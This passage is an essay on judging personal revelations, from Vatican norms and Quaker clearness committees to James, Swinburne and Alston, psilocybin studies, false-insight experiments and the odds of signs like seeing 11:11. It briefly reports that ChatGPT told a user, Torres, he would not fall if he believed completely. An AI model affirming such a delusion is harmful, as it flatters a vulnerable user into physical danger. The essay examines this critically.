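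Palmquist and Rudisill admire Kant and use his principles to defend Abraham. God had promised Abraham descendants through Isaac, who had no children yet. Abraham told his servants that both he and Isaac would come back, and although he had once argued with God to save Sodom, he did not plead for his son. Palmquist and Rudisill infer that he knew Isaac would not die. This may be a good reading of Genesis, but it makes the defense depend entirely on the promise. ChatGPT also promised Torres that he would not fall if he believed completely.

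### The Vatican's norms of 2024

In Catholic teaching, God's public revelation was complete with Christ. A private revelation can help people live by it but can't add to it, and Catholics don't have to believe any private revelation. In 2024, the Vatican's doctrinal office, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, issued *Norms for Proceeding in the Discernment of Alleged Supernatural Phenomena* to replace rules from 1978. Under the old rules, bishops had tended to declare an event either supernatural or not. The Dicastery counted no more than six cases officially resolved since 1950.

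In the Catholic Church, the local bishop gathers information about any report that seems at all credible. If he decides to go further, he appoints a commission with at least one theologian, one canon lawyer and one expert suited to the phenomenon. None of them may have any connection with the people or events involved. They question witnesses, take sworn statements and send any organic material to specialists. The bishop then proposes a judgment, which the Dicastery must approve before he announces it. Until then, he may not speak publicly in favour of the event's authenticity. If the matter stays among the people directly involved and endangers nobody else, he consults the Dicastery and then only keeps watch, so most people who feel that God has told them something will never meet a commission.

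The commission weighs in a claim's favour the person's honesty, mental balance and humility, the orthodoxy of the message, signs that the people involved didn't bring the event about themselves, and good effects such as conversions and acts of charity. The factors against a claim are plain errors about what happened, false doctrine, a sectarian spirit, the pursuit of money, power or fame, gravely immoral conduct, and mental disturbance that may have influenced the event. The norms also allow that a sincere visionary may have unconsciously added something of their own.

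The case normally ends in one of six conclusions:

| Conclusion | Finding | What the bishop does |
|---|---|---|
| *Nihil obstat* ("nothing stands in the way") | Many signs of the Holy Spirit's action and no serious problems so far | May promote the devotion |
| *Prae oculis habeatur* | Important good signs, with some confusion or risk | Examines the matter further with those involved and clarifies doctrine if necessary |
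| *Curatur* | Significant problems, but a wide following and real good effects | Doesn't ban it or encourage it, and looks for other forms of devotion |
| *Sub mandato* | A sound phenomenon that some person or group is misusing | Takes charge, unless the Vatican delegates someone else |
| *Prohibetur et obstruatur* | Very serious problems, despite some good elements | Publicly forbids adherence and explains why |
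| *Declaratio de non supernaturalitate* | Proven facts showing that the event is not supernatural | Declares this publicly |

A *nihil obstat* permits Catholics to follow the devotion prudently, but even this doesn't mean that God caused the event. The bishop has to make sure that Catholics don't mistake it for a ruling on the event's origin. Only the Pope can authorise a procedure that might end in such a ruling, and popes have rarely done so.

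The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith gives practical reasons for this caution. Declarations that an event was supernatural had led Catholics to think they were obliged to believe in it, and the expectation of a declaration had put pressure on investigators. Some judgments had also been reversed. In one case from the 1950s, a bishop ruled that the alleged apparitions were not supernatural and the Vatican agreed. A later bishop declared them supernatural in 2002, and in 2020 his successor returned to the negative judgment at the Vatican's request.

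The norms allow the Church to judge the effects of an event without deciding what caused it. National Catholic Register's *4 Features of the Vatican’s New Documents on Apparitions* gives the example of Medjugorje in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the Church has largely supported the good spiritual effects without endorsing the claim that Mary has been speaking there since 1981. An assistant can similarly accept that a night of prayer left a user calmer and kinder, and leave open what caused the change.

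In November 2025, the Church used the most negative of the six conclusions. Reuters' *Jesus did not appear on hill in France, Vatican says* (2025) reports that a Catholic mother in the small Normandy town of Dozulé had described seeing Jesus 49 times in the 1970s. The woman, Madeleine Aumont, passed on messages asking for an illuminated cross 738 metres high. (Reuters gives the height as 7.38 metres.) Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the head of the Dicastery, ruled with Pope Leo's approval that the apparitions were definitively not supernatural. Wooden's *Alleged apparitions of Jesus in Dozulé, France, not supernatural, Vatican says* reports that the cardinal's letter confirmed the local bishop's judgment.

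*The Only Cross of Salvation* (2025), the letter from the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, raises mainly doctrinal objections. One message promised salvation to all who repented at the foot of this cross, whereas Catholics believe that forgiveness comes from Christ through the sacraments. Fernández also mentions a failed prediction. A message from May 1974 asked for the cross before the end of the 1975 Holy Year because that would be the last one, but the Church was celebrating another when his letter came out. In a third message, the only visible sign offered was the attitude and words of God's "servant", which nobody could refute. This is the circular reasoning that Locke described, because the message is used as evidence for itself.

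Anyone can check the prediction about the Holy Year, but the doctrinal objections count only for people who already accept Catholic teaching. An assistant can therefore explain those objections to a Catholic user, but it can't use them as its own test of whether God has spoken.

Catholic World Report's *Diocese in Guatemala investigates alleged Eucharistic miracle involving host with reddish stains* (2026) describes another case, still open in October 2026, in which a multidisciplinary team was examining a communion wafer. It reports that only the Holy See can declare a miracle, even if the team's findings are positive.

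### Testing a message with other people

Most people who think God has spoken to them are trying to make a decision, and several traditions have procedures for such cases that are much smaller in scale than a Vatican inquiry.

Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, wrote his *Spiritual Exercises* (1548) for use on a retreat with a director. He believed that God can give a person sudden joy without any preceding cause, and that this joy is free of deception. But he warned that soon afterward people form plans of their own and credit them to God, so they should examine those plans carefully before acting on them. He thus distinguished an experience from its interpretation, even when the experience is genuine.

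Ignatius also told people not to change an earlier decision while in desolation, his word for inner darkness and restlessness. He told them to check where a train of thought ends, because one that starts well may leave them agitated or lead them to something worse than they had planned. They should tell a confessor or another experienced person about their temptations, since he thought that temptation, like a seducer, depends on secrecy. He asked spiritual directors not to push the people they guided towards one choice or another, and to warn anyone in a fervour against making a hasty vow.

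Quakers believe that anyone may receive guidance from God. In 1656 James Nayler, one of their leaders, rode into Bristol in imitation of Christ's entry into Jerusalem, and Parliament had him flogged and branded for blasphemy. Quaker meetings afterwards paid more attention to testing such guidance as a group. In a modern clearness committee, the person with a decision to make chooses about five or six people, who meet with them for two or three hours, keep everything confidential and ask only honest, open questions. In the version that the Quaker writer Parker Palmer made popular, "Have you ever thought about seeing a therapist?" breaks the rules because it is advice in the form of a question. The ban on advice protects a settled person from other people's opinions, but it would have been a bad rule for Torres once he was asking whether he could fly.

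In the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, Rabbi Eliezer and the other sages disagree about whether a type of oven called the oven of Akhnai can become ritually impure. When his arguments fail, Eliezer calls for signs. A carob tree moves a hundred cubits, a stream runs backwards and the walls of the study house begin to lean. Finally, a voice from heaven declares that Eliezer is right about the law. Rabbi Joshua answers by quoting Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." A later rabbi explains that God gave the Torah at Sinai, and that under the Torah the sages must follow the majority.

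Nobody in the story suggests that the voice is fake. Eliezer has the miracles Hobbes asked for and the outward signs Locke wanted, but he still loses because the sages don't let a voice decide a legal question. They then ban him. The Talmud describes what follows as a disaster, in which crops fail and Eliezer's grief leads to the death of the sages' leader. The story is part of a discussion of the harm that words can do. The sages could have been right about the oven and still treated Eliezer wrongly.

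Other people's judgment can also help someone recognise a message as genuine. Palmquist and Rudisill point out that the young Samuel took God's voice for a human one until a priest told him otherwise, and that in one account Muhammad's wife consulted an older Christian acquaintance before they concluded that he had met a heavenly being. But agreement doesn't prove that a message is genuine. In the biblical story that Hobbes cites, the 400 prophets agreed with one another and told the king what he wanted to hear.

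### Where prophecy is welcome

Pentecostal and charismatic churches expect God to speak through ordinary members, sometimes about another member's life, but they test what people say. Paul told the Corinthians to let two or three prophets speak while the others weighed their words, and he told the Thessalonians to "test everything; hold fast what is good", which the Vatican norms also quote. Congregations compare a prophecy with the Bible, consider the speaker's character and watch whether predictions come true. Many pastors add that nobody should marry, move house or resign only because someone else reports a word from God for them. They think such a word should confirm a conclusion the person had already reached through prayer and advice.

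The weakness of this last test is that friends who know what a person hopes for may sincerely prophesy it. But it leaves the decision with the person who has to live with it, which has a precedent in the Acts of the Apostles. Disciples at Tyre, speaking "through the Spirit", urged Paul not to go to Jerusalem, and the prophet Agabus tied himself with Paul's belt to show what would happen to Paul there. Paul took the warning seriously but still went.

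### A call to leave a job

Suppose a user writes that God is calling them to leave their job and asks an assistant to confirm it. This is a very common kind of personal revelation. Many healthy believers talk about their work this way, and nothing in the message suggests illness.

The assistant can explain what the user's tradition teaches, such as how Christians have understood work as something God may call people to or away from, what Ignatius advised about timing, or how a clearness committee works. This is explaining within a framework, which means saying what something means to people who hold a belief without asserting that the belief is true. To judge whether this user has received such a call, the assistant has only what the user has typed, whereas a bishop can question witnesses and a Quaker's friends may have known that person for years. It might answer: "I can't tell you whether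 this is God's call. I can go through how people in your church usually test one, and help you think about the decision itself."

The user can make the decision without first settling where the idea came from. Locke criticized people who treat any strong inclination as a call from heaven that they must obey, but he thought a person could safely follow a prompting that agreed with reason and Scripture. Leaving a job is usually permissible, so it passes Kant's test too, unless the user would be abandoning people who depend on them. Ignatius suggested imagining what you would advise a stranger in the same position to do, and what you would wish on your deathbed that you had chosen. The assistant can ask whether the feeling is still there after a good week at work, who else knows about it, and how the user will pay the rent. These questions could help both devout and doubtful users.

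Churches sometimes confirm a calling. Many Protestant churches distinguish a candidate's inner call to the ministry from the outer call, which the church gives after interviews, training and often years of acquaintance. A church that confirms a call is also deciding to appoint the candidate and has to live with the result if it was wrong, a responsibility that an assistant does not take on when it confirms a user's calling.

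The assistant could still affirm the call by accident while helping with the details. If the user wants a resignation letter that says "I believe God is leading me elsewhere", the assistant can write it, because the sentence states the user's own belief. But if the user asks how much to save before resigning and the assistant answers that God will provide for those he has called, it has confirmed the call and based financial advice on it.

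## What a mystical experience can show, and to whom

A church tests a call through other people and over time. Someone who has had a powerful experience may feel that they don't need such tests, because they met God or the oneness of all things directly rather than reasoning their way to it. Locke answered that strong conviction doesn't show where a message comes from, but people who have had these experiences often describe them as more like seeing than being convinced.

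### James on mystical states

The American psychologist and philosopher William James shaped the debate about mystical experience with *Lectures XVI and XVII* of *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). He said that his constitution shut him out of mystical states almost entirely, so he worked mainly from other people's accounts. He proposed four marks of such states. The first is ineffability, meaning that the person says words can't convey the experience, much as nobody can explain being in love to someone who never has been. The second is a noetic quality, meaning that the experience seems to the person to be a state of knowledge. Third, it rarely lasts longer than an hour or two. Fourth, people may prepare for it, but once it begins they feel passive, sometimes as if a superior power were holding them. James thought the first two marks were enough to make a state mystical, and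 that the other two were usual but less sharply marked.

Noetic quality is the sense of having learned something. A mystical state resembles a feeling, but the person also takes it to be an insight into truths that ordinary reasoning can't reach, and it usually keeps some authority for them afterwards. Someone who comes back from a walk and says "I saw that nothing is ever lost" is reporting a discovery rather than a feeling like happiness. In James's mildest examples, a familiar sentence suddenly seems full of meaning, as when Luther heard a fellow monk repeat the line of the creed about the forgiveness of sins and felt born anew.

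James noticed that the sense of having learned something could outlast whatever the person had learned. People who inhaled nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, felt they were seeing deeper and deeper truths. Any words they remembered afterwards were nonsense, but the sense of a profound meaning stayed. James tried the gas himself and felt the world's opposites become one, and years later he still couldn't wholly escape the insight's authority. The writer J. A. Symonds, under chloroform, felt God streaming in on him like light, then woke in despair because he thought his brain had tricked him. Later he wondered whether it had been real after all, but nothing in the experience could settle the question for him.

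James drew three conclusions about authority:

1. Well-developed mystical states usually are authoritative for the people who have them, and have a right to be. Our ordinary beliefs also depend on what seems directly present to us, so outsiders have no better kind of evidence to set against the mystic's.
2. Nobody else has a duty to accept what a mystic reports. Mystics can point out that they agree with one another, but James thought this was only an appeal to numbers, and he found less agreement than people supposed.
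3. The existence of these states undermines the claim that ordinary waking consciousness is the only judge of what we may believe. Mystical states offer hypotheses, which other people can ignore but can't refute.

In the first conclusion, James combines a fact about psychology, that people tend to believe their own mystical experiences, with permission to believe them. His defense of the permission assumes that the experience gives someone a truth to live by, which hardly describes what Torres took from ChatGPT. James also describes a "diabolical mysticism" in delusional illness, which has the same sense of importance in tiny events and the same voices and missions, but brings dread instead of comfort. He thought both kinds came from the same region of the mind, so whatever comes from there must be "sifted and tested". He wanted people who are not mystics to do this testing, but someone who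 has had a single overwhelming night and doesn't know which kind it was needs to do it too. They can't always judge by the emotional tone, because the thought of having been chosen can be very comforting.

### Swinburne and Alston

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that religious experiences are evidence for everyone, including people who have never had one. Sanderson (2025), in *Arguments from Religious Experience*, gives an introduction to his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

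1. If it seems to someone that a thing is present, then it probably is, unless there are special reasons for doubt.
2. It has seemed to many people that God was present to them.
3. In many of these cases, there are no special reasons for doubt.
4. So God probably was present to them.

Swinburne calls the first premise the principle of credulity. He defends it by pointing out that if we refused to trust any experience until someone had proved it reliable, we would lose almost everything we think we know. For example, you believe your keys are on the table because you seem to see them there. His second principle, that of testimony, is that other people's experiences are probably as they describe them. Sanderson explains that Swinburne allows four kinds of reason to doubt an experience. The conditions may have been unreliable, for example because the person had taken LSD. Similar claims in similar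 circumstances may have turned out false. Other evidence may make it very unlikely that what the person seemed to perceive was there, or it may have been there without causing the experience.

This is the last step in Swinburne's longer case. He thinks the other evidence, such as the orderliness of the universe, makes God's existence roughly as likely as not, and that religious experience then raises the probability above one half. Jäger (2017), in *Religious Experience and the Probability of Theism*, grants both of Swinburne's principles but objects on the basis of probability theory.

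Suppose that before a night of prayer, someone gives a 10% chance that God will make himself felt, a 30% chance that their brain will produce exactly the same feeling without God, and a 60% chance that they won't have the feeling. If the feeling comes, it rules out the last possibility and leaves the other two in the same ratio, one to three, so their chances are now 25% and 75%. The experience is evidence for God, since it raised that probability from 10% to 25%, but it also raised the probability of the rival explanation from 30% to 75%. However vivid the experience, the person's confidence in God's presence can't rise above 70%, their earlier confidence that the rival explanation was false. Jäger thinks faith may be reasonable even if God's existence is not more probable than not, so he doesn't conclude that believers are irrational.

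The American philosopher William Alston made the comparison with the senses more systematic. Alston (1992), in *The autonomy of religious experience*, set out to defend the idea that experience of God supports beliefs about God much as sense perception supports beliefs about the physical world. The entry on mysticism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument he developed, which has these steps:

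1. Nobody can show that sense perception is reliable without relying on it. If we say that our eyes must be reliable because they help us predict events, we still have to look to see whether the predictions came true.
2. It is rational to trust sense perception anyway, because it is an established way of forming beliefs and we have no good reason to think it unreliable.
3. Christians have an established way of forming beliefs from experiences of God, and it includes checks against Scripture, doctrine and the lessons of earlier mystics.
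4. We have no good reason to think that this practice is unreliable.
5. So it is rational for those who take part in the practice to accept the beliefs it produces, unless something overrides a particular belief.

Alston illustrates overriding with an elephant in the front yard. If you seem to see one, you may believe it is there until you learn that there are no elephants in the area or that something is wrong with your eyes. The example comes from his debate with the philosopher Evan Fales in *Contemporary Debates in Philosophy of Religion* (Peterson and VanArragon, 2020).

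### Conflicts, causes and checks

Mystics disagree about what they have met. Some describe a loving person and others an impersonal reality, such as the Brahman of the Hindu school Advaita Vedanta, and these can't both be the ultimate reality. Alston himself mentions people who think God is telling them to murder postal workers or schoolteachers. Swinburne replies that most mystics encounter the same reality and describe it in the vocabulary of their own religion. But as Sanderson notes, a Buddhist could equally say that Christians have encountered Nirvana and called it God. Swinburne's reply also contradicts some mystics' own accounts. One defence of it implies that Shankara, the great Advaita philosopher, was experiencing a loving God, although he argued that only the impersonal Brahman is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that most mystics, and perhaps all, must be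 wrong about the specifics. Swinburne can still hold that they are in touch with something, but he has to give up much of the detail they report.

Fales also thinks that natural causes explain the experiences better. He relies on the anthropologist I. M. Lewis, who found that marginalised people use mystical experiences in struggles for justice, while ambitious people use them as credentials for leadership. Fales adds evidence that mild seizures in the brain's temporal lobes can produce such experiences. Alston answers that seeing a tree also has an immediate cause in the brain, but the tree is an earlier cause, and God might likewise be an earlier cause of a mystical experience. Swinburne goes further, arguing that if God exists, he is present everywhere and is among the causes of everything that happens, so any experience that seems to be of God is of God.

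The evidence for the natural explanations is uneven. Alston objected that Lewis had concentrated on possession cults, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 1% to 2% of patients with temporal lobe epilepsy have ecstatic seizures. The encyclopedia also accepts that a plausible natural explanation weakens the religious one, because the two then compete. In the night of prayer example, such an explanation would raise the 30%.

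Fales's main objection is that nobody can check these experiences independently. We trust our eyes, he says, because we check them all the time without noticing. For example, a refrigerator looks right from several angles and feels solid. St Teresa of Avila, the sixteenth-century Spanish mystic, had tests for visions, including their good effects, a vivid memory of them, agreement with Scripture and her confessor's approval. Fales replies that an experience with natural causes could pass all of these. He thinks prophecy would be a better test if the event is unlikely, the prophet's side can't bring it about, someone recorded a specific prediction beforehand, and outsiders confirm the result. He knows of no recorded Jewish or Christian prophecy that clearly qualifies.

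Alston calls this demand "epistemic imperialism" because it holds every source of belief to the standards of sense perception. He points out that we accept your word that you feel excited, even though nobody else can check. This is a fair defence of reports about inner states, but it is less convincing for a claim about God, and least convincing for a prediction about next month, which other people can check.

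### Three reports of one night

The same person might say "I felt that everything was one", "Everything is one" and "I was shown that I am the one who must act". Each of these claims needs different support, though they can sound like one claim made with growing confidence.

The statement "I felt that everything was one" describes an experience. Swinburne's principle of testimony supports believing it, and Fales doesn't dispute that people have such feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, brain studies also suggest that mystical experiences are distinct events, not just ordinary moods that people describe in grand terms. An assistant can acknowledge the experience straight away.

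"Everything is one" is a general claim about reality. If Swinburne or Alston is right, an experience of unity gives the person some initial reason to believe what it seemed to reveal, but it is hard to say exactly what that was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such experiences are compatible with an impersonal ground of all being, a personal God, many separate souls, or a purely natural world in which they come from unusual brain activity. James had already said that the feeling of union "has no specific intellectual content whatever of its own" and can combine with very different philosophies. An assistant asked whether everything is one can therefore describe how followers of Advaita, Christian mystics and naturalists each interpret the experience, and say that the experience alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

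Alston's argument partly covers personal revelations such as "I was shown that I am the one who must act", because he includes God's "communicating a message" among the things a person might perceive. So a believer isn't irrational merely for thinking that God has told them to do something. Alston's main example is the very vivid experience of a Swiss man from James's collection, whom he calls Bonnet. The experience gave Bonnet no special role. He felt God answer that he should do God's will from day to day, in humility and poverty, and leave it to God whether he would ever be called to bear witness more conspicuously.

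The other arguments give even less support to a person's claim to have a mission. As Jäger notes, Swinburne says he is mostly concerned with experiences of God's presence, not those in which God seems to tell someone something specific. His reply about natural causes doesn't apply to messages. If God is everywhere, a person who feels that God is present may well be right, but this doesn't show that God spoke the words they heard. If it did, God would also have spoken to the people who felt commanded to kill schoolteachers. Agreement among mystics doesn't support the claim either, because thousands of people report a sense of unity but nobody else reports that this particular person was appointed.

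Calling yourself "the one" also compares you with everyone else. You can see that a hill is high, but you can't know that it is the highest in the country without knowing about the others. Likewise, your own experience can't show you that nobody else has the same task. And Alston was defending beliefs that people form within an established practice, with a long record of mistakes and experienced people to consult. Someone who works out a mission alone with a chatbot has no such practice to draw on.

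Jäger's point about probability also matters more here. Suppose that one person in a million receives a real mission and feels it, while one in a thousand has the same feeling without a mission. Then only one of every 1,001 people with the feeling has a mission. These figures are invented, and a devout person might choose very different ones. But they show how a feeling can be strong evidence, making a claim about a thousand times more probable, and still leave the claim very unlikely.

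### Psilocybin and belief

Alston thought that researchers could do little to study mystical experiences because they couldn't produce them at will, and he doubted that findings about drug experiences would apply to spontaneous ones. In 2006, Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a careful study that tried to produce them with psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms". Their 36 volunteers had never taken a hallucinogen, and all took part at least occasionally in religious or spiritual activities. Each volunteer received a high dose of psilocybin in one session and a dose of the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin) in another, two months apart. In most sessions, neither the volunteers nor the staff knew which drug the volunteer had taken.

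Of the 36 volunteers, 22 met a questionnaire's criteria for a complete mystical experience, which included noetic quality, after psilocybin, and four did after methylphenidate. Two months later, about two thirds ranked the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. Eleven of the 36 had felt strong or extreme fear during it.

The study showed that a drug can bring on the sense of having learned something profound, at least in people with spiritual interests. It didn't test whether they had learned anything. Swinburne would discount such experiences because of the drug. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher W. T. Stace argued that if two experiences feel exactly alike, we can't call one genuine and the other not merely because their causes differ. Stace has a point about what kind of experience it is, but Swinburne is asking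 whether to rely on it, and the cause matters to that. A thermometer with a match under it can show the same temperature as it would on a hot day, but that reading isn't evidence about the weather.

In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (2021), Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues surveyed 866 people who planned to attend ceremonies with psychedelics, the class of drugs that includes psilocybin and LSD. They combined nine of the questionnaire's 13 statements about reality and the mind into a score for belief in something beyond the physical world. Among the 122 people compared over time, the average score had risen by 0.33 standard deviations four weeks after the ceremony and by 0.46 after six months, which are small to moderate changes. Among the 53 who were taking a psychedelic for the first time, the rises were 0.53 and 0.73.

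Everyone in this survey had chosen to go to a ceremony, and the survey had no comparison group. The team therefore put the same questions to patients in a randomised trial for depression. The 30 patients who received psilocybin therapy moved in the same direction, by 0.45 standard deviations, while the 29 who took the antidepressant escitalopram showed no significant change. The difference between the groups was only just significant in a one-sided test.

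The other participants also seem to have mattered. In the ceremony group, people's beliefs changed more if they had felt emotionally in tune with the others, and the size of this effect depended on how readily they conformed to their peers. Belief in fate also rose, but in the group as a whole the increase had faded by six months. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that psychedelic culture reinforces belief in other realms more than belief in fate. If they are right, some of the beliefs people take away from a ceremony come from the other participants. None of the 13 statements was about the respondent having a special task, so the results don't show how often a psychedelic leads to a personal revelation.

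Later findings are mixed. In a survey by Nayak and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the share of people who believed in an ultimate reality, a higher power or a god rose from 29% before the experience to 59% after it. But the respondents were looking back, and the survey had sought out people who said that a psychedelic had changed their beliefs. The 2024 commentary *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* says that when Nayak and colleagues followed people over time, they found little or no change in metaphysical beliefs. Psychedelics probably change some people's view of reality, but nobody yet knows how often.

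Changes in belief may be good for people even if the new beliefs are false. In Timmermann's ceremony group, people who moved further from strict materialism reported greater improvements in well-being. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics and well-being* reports a similar association with idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. James would have counted such benefits in favour of an experience. They are a reason to treat the belief gently, but it may still be mistaken.

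### False insights

Psychologists have also produced the feeling of discovery on a small scale, without drugs. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, gave 3,000 people statements such as "people's core qualities are fixed" and anagrams to solve. Participants rated the statements as truer when they solved the anagram and had an "aha" moment. Solving a word puzzle is no evidence about human nature, so they seem to have attributed the feeling from the puzzle to the statement. In a second experiment, with 1,564 people, the ratings rose only when the statement and the aha moment came at the same time.

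Aha moments can also accompany wrong answers. In two experiments, *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* got people thinking about a group of related words, then gave them an anagram that looked like another word from the group. Many had an aha moment about that word, which was the wrong solution. Such false insights tend to feel weaker than true ones. *What about False Insights?* likewise reports that correct solutions came faster and brought more pleasure and certainty than incorrect ones.

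The feeling of insight does carry some information. Across several kinds of puzzle, solutions that arrive with an aha are more likely to be right than those worked out step by step. Some psychologists think this is because the feeling picks out ideas that fit what a person already knows. But experimenters can look up the answer to a puzzle, and people have years of practice with words, whereas nobody has had that kind of practice at finding out whether the universe is conscious. *The Aha! Glow* reports that even in ordinary creative work, the feeling biases how good people think their ideas are.

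The anagram experiments show that people can feel a sense of discovery about whatever idea they are considering at the time. During a psychedelic session or a long late-night conversation, someone else may be supplying that idea. The experiments can't show that mystical insights are false, and an aha over an anagram is much milder than an experience that someone ranks among the most meaningful of their life.

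### Johnson's warning

In 2021, the psychologist Matthew Johnson, who worked on the psilocybin research at Johns Hopkins, warned scientists and clinicians against bringing their own religious or spiritual beliefs into psychedelic treatment, whether by using them to explain a patient's visions or by putting a statue of the Buddha in the room. He thought they should support patients and let them find their own meaning, if any, in the experience. A clinician has no professional expertise in ultimate reality, and patients of another faith or none may feel unwelcome. A patient may also treat the therapist as a guru, a role some therapists would enjoy. The findings of Timmermann and colleagues on conformity strengthen his case, since they suggest that what people come to believe depends partly on those around them.

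The philosopher Peter Sjöstedt-Hughes disagreed in 2023, arguing that patients often come out of a session with questions about reality that they can't put aside. He thought therapists should offer them an optional discussion of metaphysics, because it may help them make sense of the experience and keep its benefits. Staying silent isn't always neutral. A therapist who tells a patient that it was only brain chemistry is also interpreting the experience, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the experience doesn't verify that interpretation any more than the others. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* suggests that the problem may be less pressing than it first seemed, given the newer findings on belief change, but agrees that therapists need a way to handle it.

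Johnson's warning is most persuasive when a therapist tells a patient which interpretation is true. Describing several interpretations, with the arguments for and against each, is explaining within a framework, and a patient who asks for that should be able to get it. An assistant could do the same for a user who writes, the morning after taking mushrooms, that everything is one. But if the user then asks whether they were chosen that night to tell the world, the assistant can't find the answer in these interpretations. Physicalism, idealism and panpsychism (the view that mind is present in all things) are theories about reality as a whole, and none of them implies that a particular person has a task.

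## Signs, coincidences and a chatbot's agreement as evidence

People who believe they were chosen often cite more than one overwhelming experience. They may keep seeing 11:11 on the clock, remember a prediction that came true, or have asked an AI assistant that agreed with them. How much each of these should count as evidence is a question of probability, and the method is the same for a sign from God, a glitch in a simulation and a chatbot's agreement.

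### How much a sign is worth

The likelihood ratio of an observation is how probable it is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose you suspect that a coin has heads on both sides. You toss it and get heads. A double-headed coin always lands heads and an ordinary one does so half the time, so the ratio is 1 divided by ½, or 2. An observation with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and one with a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. The rule for changing your mind is:

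odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that, before any signs, the chance that a particular person was chosen for a secret mission is one in a million. This is generous, since it allows for about 8,000 such people in the world. A sign that is twice as likely if they were chosen as if they weren't raises the chance to about two in a million. Ten independent signs of that strength multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which brings the chance to about 0.1%. With twenty, it would be slightly more likely than not that they were chosen. So a person who says "it can't all be coincidence" has a point, provided that the signs are independent and that nobody picked them out of a larger number of events.

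Remembered signs rarely meet either condition. Once someone decides that a number matters, they look for it and keep finding it, whether or not they have a mission. The first sighting might have a likelihood ratio of 2, but later ones have ratios close to 1, so ten signs are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Selecting evidence can mislead people even more. A fair coin gives ten heads in a row only about once in 1,024 tries, but anyone can expect to find ten heads to pick out of twenty tosses. We remember selectively in the same way, without noticing. An essay from Macmillan Learning points out that people forget the premonitions that no phone call or accident followed. Without knowing how many of those there were, nobody can work out how strong the successful ones are as evidence.

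### Seeing 11:11

Someone who is awake from 7:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night has 960 waking minutes, two of which are 11:11 on a 12-hour clock. A glance at a random moment therefore has a 2 in 960 chance of catching one. If they look at a clock, phone or dashboard 100 times a day, or 700 times a week, they will see 11:11 about 1.5 times a week on average by chance alone. About 77% of weeks will include at least one sighting, and nearly one in five will include three or more. If they also count 1:11, 2:22, 3:33, 4:44 and 5:55, the average rises to about five sightings a week.

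The uncertain part is how often a person checks the time. Beitman (2020), in *Why Do I Keep Seeing the Same Numbers on My Clocks?*, notes that the more often you check, the more often you will see your number. People also don't check at random times. Someone who always looks at the clock shortly before an 11:15 meeting will see 11:11 much more often than average.

People also forget the other times they see on the clock. An article from Bottom Line Inc suggests that 1:11 and 11:11 stand out because they look distinctive on a digital display, and it mentions a woman who keeps seeing 3:03, her house number in high school. IFLScience's *Do You See 11:11 More Than You'd Expect?* gives 11:11 as a common example of the frequency illusion, in which something seems to turn up everywhere once you start noticing it.

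The strength of this evidence depends on how often a chosen person would see the number. Suppose it is in 90% of weeks. A week with a sighting then has a ratio of 90/77, or about 1.2. Even if chosen people saw 11:11 every week, the ratio would be only 1.3. A week without a sighting has a ratio of 10/23, or about 0.4, so it cancels roughly five weeks with sightings. If seeing any sign counts as evidence for a claim, not seeing it has to count as evidence against the claim.

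A curious person could spend two weeks writing down the time whenever they look at a clock. That would be a bad idea for someone already frightened by the number, because they would end up watching for it all day.

### Coincidences among millions

Some coincidences are far more striking than a time on a clock. In 1989 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller described the "law of truly large numbers": with a large enough sample, "any outrageous thing is likely to happen." In one of their examples, quoted in Singal's *Coincidences* (2004), something that happens to one person in a million each day happens 250 times a day in a country of 250 million people, or close to 100,000 times a year.

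Diaconis and Mosteller's best-known case is a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice. Newspapers gave the odds as 1 in 17 trillion, which is the chance that someone who buys one ticket in each of two lotteries will win both. Diaconis and Mosteller called this the correct answer to a not very relevant question. Millions of Americans buy tickets, many of them repeatedly, and two other statisticians calculated that a double winner somewhere in the country within seven years was more likely than not.

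The science writer George Musser isn't entirely satisfied with this answer. In *Coincidences in My Life Have Me Wondering* (Nautilus, 2026), he describes meeting an American backpacker called Chris in Khartoum, then running into him by chance in Nairobi, in a Malawian village, in a car that stopped for Musser when he was hitchhiking, and a year later on a street corner in Honolulu. Musser says a one-in-a-billion event may happen to somebody every day but is still very unlikely to happen to you, so you are right to look for a reason when it does. For example, a coin that lands heads 30 times in a row is surely a trick coin.

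Musser is right that it is reasonable to look. But even for one person, the relevant chance is that of any coincidence that would have amazed them, not just the one that happened. If 10,000 coincidences would each strike you as uncanny, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of happening to you on a given day, you should expect three or four a year. When chance is a poor explanation, the next candidate is usually an ordinary common cause. Backpackers in Africa follow the same few routes and look for the same cheap hostels. Musser thinks this may help explain his meetings with Chris, though he doesn't think it settles the matter.

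When Musser tracked Chris down decades later, he learned that on the night after their meeting in Nairobi, Chris had felt God call him to be a doctor. Chris later went to medical school. The meetings are poor evidence that God called him, because backpackers with no calling would run into each other just as often. This doesn't make medicine the wrong choice, and Chris may have had other reasons to believe in the call.

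It is reasonable to notice coincidences. *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who noticed that a doctor injured during an autopsy had symptoms like those of the patients on Semmelweis's own ward. The coincidence helped lead him to a theory of contagion, which he could test by having doctors wash their hands and counting the deaths. But the belief "I was chosen" often makes no prediction that could turn out to be false.

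### Statements that fit almost anyone

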